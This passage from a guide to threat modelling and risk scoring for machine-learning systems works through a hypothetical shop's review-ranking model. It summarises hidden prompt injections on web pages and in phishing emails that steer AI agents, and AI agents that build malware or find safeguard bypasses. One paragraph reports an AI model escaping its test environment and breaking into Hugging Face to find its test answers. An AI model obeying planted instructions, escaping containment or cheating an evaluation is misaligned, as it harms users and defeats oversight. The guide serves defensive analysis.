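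Prompt injection is also common outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) confirmed planted instructions on thousands of web pages, most of them made from a small set of templates. This reuse suggests that the attack is easy, since an attacker can copy a template without knowing how to write one. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails that targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant.

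These pages and emails show that people are trying to attack agents, but not how often the agents obey. They also suggest why poisoned web text is much harder to find in the record. Someone who can write on a web page can plant an instruction that works as soon as an agent reads it. They could instead plant poison that might work months later, after a developer has collected the page, filtered it and trained a model on it. Most criminals would choose the instruction. The people behind tools such as Poison Fountain choose poison, but none of the cases above shows whether they have succeeded.

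### What a short list of attacks proves

An attack with few recorded cases is not necessarily unlikely. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". The research firm Gartner had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022, but nothing in the database suggests that this happened.

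But an attack enters the record only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Poisoning is hard to notice because a backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears. The files with the hidden program had been online for days before the attacker switched on their templates, and anyone who tried the models during that time would have seen normal answers.

Suppose that victims notice one poisoning in ten and disclose one in five of those they notice. Each attack then has a 2% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none of *n* attacks becomes public is 0.98ⁿ. That is 36% for 50 attacks and 5% for 150. With these invented figures, an empty public record would rule out thousands of attacks but not several dozen.

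The record also distorts comparisons between attacks. A phishing page has to reach strangers, so somebody usually sees it. If phishing campaigns and poisonings were equally common, but half of the phishing campaigns became public and only 2% of the poisonings did, the record would contain 25 times as many phishing campaigns as poisonings.

There is some direct evidence that victims stay silent. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever got around their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Their descriptions were less dramatic than that number:

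| What they described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The researchers present these as incidents that the media had not covered. Two of the evasion cases were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that these were intentional. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees labelling training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. They needed no technical skill to do this and already had all the access they required.

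Three probable attacks among 139 volunteers is too few for a reliable rate, but it is more than one would expect from the public record. This doesn't show that hidden attacks are widespread, because profitable attacks tend to leave traces, such as missing money or a customer's complaint. Security companies also search hard for new cases on public sites, since finding one brings them publicity. A lack of known cases is therefore stronger evidence that attacks are rare for downloaded models, which any outsider can scan, than for a company's private training data, which only the company can check.

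Large numbers in the record can also mislead. Claw Times reports on a fake OpenAI repository with 244,000 downloads. The security company HiddenLayer said that most of the 667 accounts that liked it appeared to be automatically generated, and that the download count might be inflated too.

### When agents do the work

Past records are also a weaker guide to the future if attacks are getting easier. Much of the work in Berlin's account was engineering, which AI agents can now do. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found an agent, built with a tool called ARTEX, that was creating and publishing malicious models on Hugging Face. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the first "model" was a password stealer with no real weights. It ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys.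 Five hours later the same account uploaded another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The attack was clumsy, but attackers who lose almost nothing by failing aren't deterred from trying again. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports, based on research by the security company Check Point, that other criminals have used the same tool to steal passwords and signing certificates. Stolen certificates could weaken signature checking, one of the cheaper defences, because a thief can use them to give a malicious file a valid signature.

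An OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, looking for the answers to its test. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, counts about 17,600 recovered actions in four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour around the clock, which shows how much work an agent can do. A method that assumes an attacker weighs the gain against the risk of prison would have missed this threat, because no criminal made that choice.

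Agents can also supply the expertise. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods at bypassing language models' safeguards, and *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (2026) describes agents that design membership inference attacks. Both are research projects, though *AutoMIA* warns that criminals could use its system to find stronger attacks.

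None of this makes poisoning the most likely attack on the shop. Of the $1,000 that poisoning costs the seller, $400 goes on writing reviews and casting votes, and $600 on old accounts that look genuine. If an agent cuts the $400 to $20, the total falls to $620, and with $2,000 at stake the seller would still expect to lose $120. If the same agent cuts the cost of an evasive review from $300 to $30, the expected profit from evasion rises from $550 to $820. Cheaper labour makes attacks more likely in general, but it helps the easy attacks too. The accounts remain expensive because an agent can't make them older, so the shop gains more from rules based on an account's age and purchases than from rules that only make fake reviews tedious to write.

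### What practitioners fear

Some teams take their likelihoods from surveys of other practitioners, which have put poisoning near the top for years. When Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 companies in 2020, most did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning, but poisoning was their main worry. In 2026 the consulting firm PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, and more than half of those asked about AI-enabled attacks put data poisoning in their top five (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*).

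The incidents look different. Phishers cropped logos, and criminals spread ordinary malware through model-sharing sites and hid instructions in web pages. The confirmed poisoning on Hugging Face involved edited templates, not the misleading training records PwC asked about.

Part of the difference comes from the questions asked. Half of the security and technology executives PwC surveyed ranked attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness, more than chose any other threat, but a company can be badly prepared for something that will probably never happen to it. People are also more likely to mention a threat when a survey lists it. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked an open question about security challenges before naming any attack. They counted 52 mentions of data problems such as leaks, 35 of ordinary security and 21 of attacks on machine learning,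 of which only seven named poisoning.

The survey also included a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Concern about the real attacks rose with knowledge of the subject, but having experienced an incident made no significant difference. Reading about poisoning can make someone worry about it more without making their company's training data any more exposed.

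Of the 139 respondents, 17.2% thought they were likely or very likely to be attacked within the next 12 months, and about half thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Few had any attacks to base an estimate on. Their reasons are more useful than their ratings. In fourteen replies, respondents dismissed poisoning because outsiders couldn't reach the training data, which a team can check. The shop would learn more by asking its labellers and moderators what they have seen in the past year than how worried they are. The case of the sabotaged labels came to light through a question about what people had seen.

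## Scoring and ranking threats

The shop now has a list of threats and some idea of who might carry out each one. To rank the threats, it has to combine likelihood with harm. If it can estimate likelihood as a percentage and harm in dollars, it can multiply the two. Teams often can't make those estimates, so they use words or points instead.

### Points that reverse the order

Many teams start with a grid called a risk matrix. They rate the likelihood and harm of each threat as low, medium or high, and the cell where the two ratings meet gives the priority. Governments use finer versions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which compares pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats on one matrix of likelihood and impact.

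A grid is quick, and it reliably separates a threat that is high in both likelihood and harm from one that is low in both. Problems start when a team turns the ratings into numbers and multiplies them. Suppose the shop scores each from 1 to 5. The likelihood score rises by one point at annual probabilities of 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, and the harm score does so at $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. The figures for the two threats are invented.

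| | Evasive reviews | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 70% | 4% |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 2 |
| Harm | $8,000 | $900,000 |
| Harm score | 2 | 4 |
| Likelihood score × harm score | 10 | 8 |
| Actual risk per year | $5,600 | $36,000 |

Evasion gets the higher score, although poisoning carries more than six times the risk. The scores are ordinal, so they show order but don't measure the distance between them. A harm score of 4 is twice a score of 2 but represents more than 100 times the harm.

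The shop could avoid most of this by making every band on both scales span a factor of ten, and then adding the scores instead of multiplying them. This works like adding logarithms. A chance between 10% and 100% would score 5 and a chance between 1% and 10% would score 4, so evasion would get 5 + 2 = 7 and poisoning 4 + 4 = 8. Two threats one point apart could still be in the wrong order, because values in the same band can differ by up to a factor of ten. Threats two points apart would be in the right order unless one falls in an open-ended band at the top or bottom of a scale.

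Louis Anthony Cox analysed risk matrices mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. These matrices can do worse than chance when the more severe threats are less likely.

A grid with two rows and two columns can rank threats in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and harm each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two add up to 0.75 for every threat. A threat with a likelihood of 0.6 and a harm of 0.15 has one high rating, so it gets medium priority, but its risk (likelihood times harm) is only 0.09. A threat with a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 has no high rating, so it gets low priority, but its risk is 0.14. Every medium threat in this example has a risk below 0.125, while every low one has a risk of at least 0.125. Security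 threats often follow roughly this pattern of harm rising as likelihood falls, since people try simple tricks every day and only rarely attempt something that could ruin a company.

### DREAD, CVSS and a score for agents

DREAD, which Microsoft used alongside STRIDE, averages an assessor's scores for damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is), affected users and discoverability. The scores are subjective, and averaging them makes little sense because it mixes likelihood with harm. On a scale from 1 to 10, a devastating attack that hardly anyone could find or carry out might score 10 for damage and affected users and 1 for everything else, an average of 4.6. A nuisance that scores 5 on everything would rank above it. The average would also stay the same if the devastating attack scored one point lower for damage and one point higher for discoverability.

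The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software. An assessor answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need a login, and how badly they could damage the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are rated medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

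The CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, and it is the same for everyone who runs the software. It leaves out how likely anyone is to use the flaw and what the system is worth to its owner. Ahmed (2026), in *Why Vulnerability Management Must Move Beyond CVSS*, argues for adding exploitability, the importance of the asset and the attacker's possible paths. CVSS also fits learning systems badly because some attacks, such as a seller posting fake reviews through the ordinary form, don't use a software flaw, so there may be nothing to score.

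OWASP, the security community behind the AI Exchange, is still developing AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. An assessor must start with a CVSS 4.0 score and then add to it according to what the agent can do. The assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1.

For the refund agent described earlier, some of the factors might look like this:

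| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It pays small refunds in the live system without asking anyone |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can change things, but only through a short list of tools |
| Natural language | 1 | The text it reads can directly lead it to act |
| Memory | 0 | It keeps nothing between tasks |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own tools or instructions |

The idea behind AIVSS is sound, because the same flaw does more damage in a system that can take actions. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor.

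OWASP also warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. It tells teams never to average them and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are critical, but to act on the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 because it crosses from medium to high. The advice against averaging is right, but the rule about bands is more doubtful, since it makes that gap of 0.4 matter while letting a team ignore a gap of 1.8 between 7.0 and 8.8. The inputs are ordinal too, yet the formula uses 0, 0.5 and 1 as quantities. Nobody has shown that an agent with "partial" autonomy adds half as much risk as one with full autonomy.

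AIVSS would help the shop with its refund agent but not with its ranking model, which isn't an agent. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed an even narrower scheme, also modelled on CVSS. It would grade jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, by what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

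### How far assessors disagree

A score is of little use if it depends mainly on who assigns it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated common types of vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings than they had before. CVSS has detailed written definitions and has been used for years, so a team's home-made scale for poisoning is unlikely to be more consistent.

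A one-point disagreement can change a ranking. If a second assessor at the shop gave poisoning a harm score of 5 instead of 4, its total would rise from 8 to 10, tying it with evasion.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* calls for research into how consistent ranking schemes are between people and for one person over time. It also describes how ranking goes wrong before anyone assigns a score, because teams rank the threats that come to mind first or stop searching once they have found enough to fill the budget. It suggests finishing the question of what can go wrong before deciding what to do about it, and stating which ranking scheme the team is using.

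The shop can check that its scores are consistent with little effort. Two people score the list separately, then discuss only the threats on which they differ by more than one step. Often they will have imagined different attacks. One may have been thinking of a single fake review and the other of a backdoor that stays in the model for months, in which case the list should contain both as separate threats.

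### FRAME: from a questionnaire to a score

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a scoring method built for attacks on machine learning. It is meant for people who know their own system well but aren't experts in such attacks.

Someone who works with the system answers 33 questions about it with one attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee. A team worried about both has to fill in the questionnaire twice. Four questions cover the type of model and data, 18 cover what the attacker can know and do and what checks are in place, and the last 11 cover the severity of various kinds of harm. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. For example, a general question about wrong outputs becomes one about low-quality reviews at the top of the page.

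FRAME turns the answers about access and harm into numbers from 0 to 1. It has a list of nearly 80 attacks, more than 50 of which are variants of poisoning, and a table of the factors and harms that apply to each. It scores an attack in five steps:

1. Feasibility: multiply the scores of all the factors the attack depends on, take the logarithm, and rescale the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
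2. Success rate: look up how often similar attacks worked against similar systems in published research.
3. Likelihood: multiply feasibility by the success rate. If the attack can be either digital or physical (such as a sticker on a road sign), combine the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − *L*_digital) × (1 − *L*_physical).
4. Harm: combine the severities of all the harms the attack would do.
5. Score: multiply likelihood by harm and by 10, with a maximum of 10.

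The formula printed for step 4 contains a mistake. It multiplies together (1 − severity) for each harm, so the result falls as the harms get worse. Shapira and colleagues write that it should rise with both the number and the severity of the harms, and the formula that fits this description is

harm = 1 − (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

where *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the severities. For severities of 0.8 and 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.1 and the corrected one gives 0.9. The corrected version also has the same form as the formula for combining likelihoods in step 3.

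When FRAME finds no closely matching studies for estimating an attack's success rate, it loosens the criteria in stages and gives the looser matches less weight. Suppose the nearest studies average 60% with a weight of 3, and a wider group averages 90% with a weight of 1. The estimate is (3 × 60% + 1 × 90%) ÷ 4 = 67.5%. FRAME gives some attacks a score of zero whatever the other answers are, such as attacks that need exact output scores when the system shows only its decisions.

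In an example of these steps with invented numbers, the factors for the least feasible attack on the shop's list multiply to 0.004.

| | Evasive review | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the factors | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Feasibility after rescaling | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success rate | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Harm | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Score | 5.6 | 3.6 |

### A review-ranking system

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems. One of them scores product reviews for an online marketplace and shows the best ones first, much as the shop's model does. The attacker can post reviews by posing as a buyer. The table gives FRAME's five highest scores, and the scores after adversarial retraining, a form of robust training in which the model learns from examples of attacks.

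| Threat | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error, using the order of the reviews as feedback | 5.984 | 1.795 |
| Evasion using a surrogate model trained on public reviews | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Reviews that slow the system down, found by timing its responses | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Reviews that slow the system down, found with a surrogate model | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Copying the model by watching how it orders reviews | 2.682 | 2.682 |

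The researchers calculated the last column by multiplying both evasion scores by 30%, the success rate of evasion after retraining. The other three scores stayed the same because retraining doesn't address those attacks. A slowdown attack now ranks highest.

This calculation counts the success rate twice, because the original score of 5.984 already includes one. If evasion used to succeed 80% of the time and now succeeds 30% of the time, its score should fall to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5% of the original, or 2.244 instead of 1.795. If it used to succeed 60% of the time, its score should only halve, to 2.992, and it would still be the top threat. The paper doesn't break down the original score, so readers can't tell which corrected score is right.

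Even if the new order is correct, it would be a poor guide to what the marketplace should do next. The system's owners considered slowdowns less serious because users and administrators would notice them quickly. It is also hard to see what someone posing as a buyer would gain by delaying reviews. FRAME's questions cover what an attacker can know and reach, but not what they want, what resources the attack would take or whether they have an easier way to get it. Its "likelihood" is closer to the chance that an attack would work if somebody tried it.

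Poisoning didn't make the top five here, but for a system that directs traffic in a mobile network, FRAME ranked a backdoor planted through poisoned data first, with a score of 7.0. Its rankings therefore vary with the system. The shop retrains every week on its customers' reviews and votes, so its answers might well lead FRAME to rank poisoning higher than it did for the marketplace.

### How much to trust the scores

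The evaluation of FRAME covered three e-commerce systems, two communications networks and an email filter. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed that the threats FRAME ranked highest were the most serious. Three experts in attacks on machine learning then discussed FRAME's results and jointly rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The lowest rating was 8, for a system that ranks product photos.

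These ratings show only that the experts found the results plausible. People who read a reasonable list before judging it tend to accept its order and may not think of what is missing. Because the three experts gave one joint answer, we also can't tell how much they disagreed. A better test would have each expert rank the threats alone, without seeing FRAME's list, and compare the results. It would also have two people from the same company fill in the questionnaire separately. The experts did spot one gap. The questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attack needs, although attacks that need many are easier to detect.

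Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the success rates from papers published since 2010, and the extraction was about 80% accurate in a manual check of 50 records. Computer vision was the subject of 56% of the papers, and only 4% of the records described attacks on availability, so the estimates for slowing down a text system probably come from records that match that attack only loosely. Researchers also choose their own targets and seldom publish attacks that fail, so a published rate is likely to be higher than what a seller would achieve against a live shop.

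Rescaling the feasibility scores causes a more basic problem, because each score then depends on which other attacks are on the list. If somebody adds a nearly impossible attack to the shop's list, with a factor product of 0.000004, that attack becomes the new zero point. The rescaled feasibility of poisoning then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and its score rises from 3.6 to 5.76. This puts poisoning above evasion, at 5.6, even though nothing about either attack has changed.

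For the same reason, a measure that made every attack ten times less feasible would barely change the scores. A team also cannot compare scores between systems. Evasion scored 7.48 for the email filter and 5.984 for the review system, but the two scores are on different scales. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a company with several models could score each one separately and merge the results into one list, which would mix different scales.

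Multiplying the factors also lowers the score of any attack that depends on many of them. If every factor is 0.8, an attack with four factors scores 0.41 and one with nine scores 0.13. In FRAME's table, poisoning depends on more factors than evasion. Some of the difference reflects real obstacles, but some depends on how finely FRAME divides those obstacles into factors. If FRAME had split "can the attacker change the training data?" into two questions, poisoning would have looked harder.

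FRAME's questionnaire may be more useful than its scores. It covers 18 kinds of access and 11 kinds of harm for a particular attacker. A team that answers "very easy" to the question about getting reviews into the training data has identified a possible route for poisoning, whatever the resulting score.

### A list of threats is not a list of defences

To choose a defence, the shop needs to know how much risk each option would remove, which even a perfect ranking of threats doesn't show. Suppose its largest risk is evasive reviews at $10,000 a year, followed by poisoning at $6,000 and bought votes at $5,000. Robust training would cut the first by 20%, removing $2,000 of risk. Ignoring accounts less than six months old would halve the other two, removing $5,500, so it is the better defence even though it does nothing about the largest threat.

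To rank defences, the shop needs each defence's cost and an estimate of its effect on each threat. With five threats and eight possible defences, that is 40 estimates, although many will be zero. The estimates also have to be in units the shop can add up, such as dollars of risk, which rules out AIVSS and FRAME scores.

Shapira and colleagues leave this to future work. They say a language model could suggest generic defences for the threats FRAME finds, but that its suggestions wouldn't account for a system's constraints or how a defence might affect the system's performance. The retraining example is a first step, since it identifies which attacks one defence addresses and estimates how much that defence helps.

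### Breaking an attack into steps

Another approach is to estimate the loss directly instead of scoring threats. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from each success. They developed the method to model the risk from criminals who use AI in cyberattacks and have not applied it to attacks on machine-learning systems, but the arithmetic would be the same.

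Suppose 20 sellers each try to poison the shop's model twice a year. An attempt has to get through four steps, and each chance assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get hold of enough accounts | 80% |
| Get the fake reviews past the filter | 50% |
| Change the model enough to move the product up | 30% |
| Stay there for a week without anyone noticing | 50% |

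The chance of getting through all four is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6%. With 40 attempts a year and $5,000 of damage per successful attempt, the risk is 40 × 0.06 × $5,000 = $12,000 a year.

Laying out the steps helps a team find the bottleneck, the step that holds attackers back most, and decide where to intervene, which a score such as 5.984 does not. Here the bottleneck is the third step. If a new tool made that step certain to succeed, the risk would more than triple, to $40,000, while making the first step certain would raise it only to $15,000. Lowering the third step's chance of success by ten percentage points would remove a third of the risk, while the same reduction in the first step would remove only an eighth.

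Murray and colleagues describe another way to find bottlenecks, from work by Rodriguez and colleagues, which counts any step that takes at least 10% of an attacker's total resources. By that rule, buying old accounts and producing the reviews and votes were both originally bottlenecks for the shop's poisoner. Once an AI agent can produce the reviews and votes using few resources, only buying the accounts remains a bottleneck.

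The steps are rarely independent. An account with a long purchase history is harder to get, but its reviews are more likely to pass the filter. If the shop measured the filter's 50% figure on new accounts, it would underestimate the threat from a seller who buys old ones. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links between steps.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each. The experts follow a structured procedure to reduce the influence of whoever speaks first or loudest. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from the ranges thousands of times, multiplying them each time, to produce a range for the risk instead of a single figure.

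Suppose each of the four quantities for the shop could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the risk of poisoning is probably within a factor of four of $12,000, or between $3,000 and $48,000. Suppose the risk from evasion is $8,000, give or take a factor of two. Poisoning would then be the larger risk in only about two-thirds of the simulated years, but a table of single scores would rank it first without showing that uncertainty.

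Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real losses to check such a model against. Its advantage is that its predictions can be shown to be wrong. If the shop predicts two or three successful poisonings a year and finds none after a proper search, it can look for the step it misjudged.

A panel of experts is impractical for a team with one security engineer, but the multiplication takes only an afternoon. Such a team could use a grid to drop the threats that are clearly low on both axes, then estimate the remaining five or six in steps. If two ranges overlap as much as those for poisoning and evasion, replacing the weakest guess with a measurement is more useful than arguing about which threat ranks first. For example, the shop could use the poisoning simulation described earlier to check its guess that 30% of attempts would move the product up.

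## What a defence costs and what it is worth

The value of a defence is the risk it removes minus everything it costs. Over a year, that is

value = (risk without the defence − residual risk) − (building + computing + lost accuracy + friction for users + upkeep).

Take the shop's option of ignoring accounts less than six months old, which removed $5,500 of risk a year in an earlier example. With invented costs, the other half of the sum might look like this:

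| Cost | Per year |
|---|---|
| Building ($2,000 spread over four years) | $500 |
| Computing | $0 |
| Lost accuracy, because the model learns from fewer reviews | $1,500 |
| Friction, because new customers complain that their votes don't count | $700 |
| Upkeep | $300 |
| Total | $3,000 |

The rule is worth $2,500 a year. A team that counted only its engineers' time as a cost would have put the figure at $4,700, because it would have left out the cost of worse rankings and annoyed customers, for which the shop receives no bill.

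### What robust training costs

The usual method of robust training uses gradients to find a small change to an example that would mislead the model, refines that change over several steps, and then trains the model on the altered example. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found that the time for one pass through the data grew linearly with the number of steps, from 7.8 to 110.5 seconds in the settings it measured.

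*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) timed complete training runs with 10 steps per example on three standard small-image datasets. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed single passes with 20 steps.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, full run | 3.25 minutes | 18.73 minutes | 5.8 |
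| CIFAR-100, full run | 8.07 minutes | 36.63 minutes | 4.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, full run | 64.68 minutes | 230.21 minutes | 3.6 |
| *Ignition Phase*, one pass | 19.25 seconds | 123.85 seconds | 6.4 |

Raff and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper, say adversarial training multiplies the computing needed by 100 to more than 1,000. The figure is now far lower for image models of this size and is still falling. Asante and colleagues attack only the 20% of examples in each batch whose scores shift most when the program crops, flips or otherwise harmlessly alters the picture. This cut the CIFAR-100 training run to 15.95 minutes and slightly improved the model's resistance to attack.

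Lost accuracy is often the larger drawback of a defence, and papers on robust models seldom report it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary models, and 184 of them were matched to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages. Its two CIFAR-10 rows cover, respectively, attackers who may change every pixel slightly and attackers who may change the picture by a limited total amount.

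| Benchmark | Accuracy of robust models | Points lost against a matched ordinary model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit per pixel | 87.5% | 7.6 | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit in total | 91.8% | 3.5 | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 8.5 | 46.7% |

About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the average losses are 4 to 14 points. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Losses are also smaller on easy tasks. On handwritten digits, *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* found that its ordinary and robust models differed by at most ten test images.

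A team should compare the robust model with the model it would otherwise deploy. If that is the best ordinary model available, the average loss in Bunzel's data is 7.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

### Private training, filters and screens

Privacy-preserving training has a similar drawback. The standard method, differentially private training, limits how far any one example can move the weights and then adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained this way. The model's privacy guarantee is ε = 2, which means that removing any one passage of 1,024 tokens from the training data would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny chance of failure.

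VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a test of general knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8% against 71.3%. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also has a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. In return, VaultGemma never continued a training passage from memory when the researchers prompted it with the openings of about a million of them. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so at least occasionally.

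The amount of computing that differentially private training needs depends heavily on how well a team chooses its settings. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) found that the usual rules for dividing computing between model size and data work badly for private training. Well-chosen settings needed between a fifth and a hundredth of the computing that baseline settings did, for similar privacy and quality. A team that gets a very high estimate may have the wrong settings.

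A faster method may also be able to replace private training. *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification* (2026) compared private training with suppressing some features of the data, in a model that classifies household internet traffic. Private training took about 3.4 times as long per round, and neither method was consistently better at resisting membership inference attacks. But only private training comes with a guarantee, which also covers attacks nobody has tried yet.

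Filters on training data and screens on a live system's inputs or outputs have a different pattern of costs. Most of the bill depends on how many items go through and how many good ones the filter stops:

yearly cost = items × price per check + good items flagged × cost of each mistake.

Suppose a language model checks the shop's 260,000 reviews a year at $0.002 each and wrongly flags 2% of them. Staff take two minutes to clear each false alarm, which costs $1 in wages. The checks then cost $520 a year and the false alarms cost $5,200. A model at half the price that wrongly flagged 3% would save $260 but add $2,600 in wages. The shop should therefore compare filters by their false alarm rates before their prices.

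### When a robust model pays for itself

Raff and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether a robust model is worth having. It uses these quantities:

- *A*: the accuracy of the ordinary model
- *z*: the accuracy lost by making it robust
- *p*: the share of all inputs that are attacks
- *c*ₙ and *c*ₐ: the cost of an ordinary error and of an error that an attacker causes
- *D*: the extra cost of the robust model, per prediction

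Here *p* is a share of inputs, not the chance of an attack in a given year. The rule assumes that every attack beats the ordinary model, and that attacks beat the robust model only as often as it makes ordinary mistakes. The average cost of a prediction is then

ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

robust model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*) + *D*

Subtracting one from the other, most of the terms cancel. The robust model pays when

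*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* + *D*.

The left side is the harm from attacks that no longer work. The right side is the harm from extra mistakes on honest inputs, plus the extra cost. (The paper's own equations contain two slips. One leaves out a *z*, and the one with training costs has a minus sign where it needs a plus. The simplified results that follow them are correct.)

If both kinds of error cost the same and *D* is zero, the rule shrinks to *pA* > *z*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose no more than 0.95 points. Hardly any of the models in Bunzel's data meet that standard, so the case for a robust model nearly always depends on attackers' errors costing more than ordinary ones. With *A* = 0.95, *z* = 0.05 and *D* = 0, they must cost at least this much more:

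| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attacker's error, as a multiple of an ordinary one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 556 |
| 0.1% | 55.5 |
| 1% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 0.5 |

Such multiples do occur. In an example from Raff and colleagues, a bank that wrongly approves a loan to an ordinary customer can usually recover some of the money, whereas a fraudster moves it abroad. A multiple of 100 is plausible for a fraud detector but much less plausible for a model that sorts holiday photos.

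The assumption about the robust model is generous. In Bunzel's data, the robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row were right 87.5% of the time on ordinary pictures but only 53.4% under attack. Replacing (*A* − *z*) with 0.534 and setting *z* to 0.076 raises the multiples to about 142 when 0.1% of inputs are attacks and 14 when 1% are. The assumption about the ordinary model is too harsh if attackers know little about it. Raff and colleagues cite tests in realistic settings where such attacks worked at most a third of the time. If the robust model in the main example cut their success rate from 33% to 10%, the multiples would be about 217 and 22.

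### Not knowing how many attacks there are

Most teams can measure *A* and *z* in an afternoon, but the share of attacks is much harder to know. A tenfold change in that share changes the required multiple roughly tenfold.

Suppose an ordinary ranking error costs the shop $1 and a fake review that gets through costs $20. Robust training adds $250 to each weekly run, which is $13,000 a year, or five cents for each of 260,000 reviews. The shop thinks attacks make up either 0.1% or 1% of reviews, and considers the two rates equally likely.

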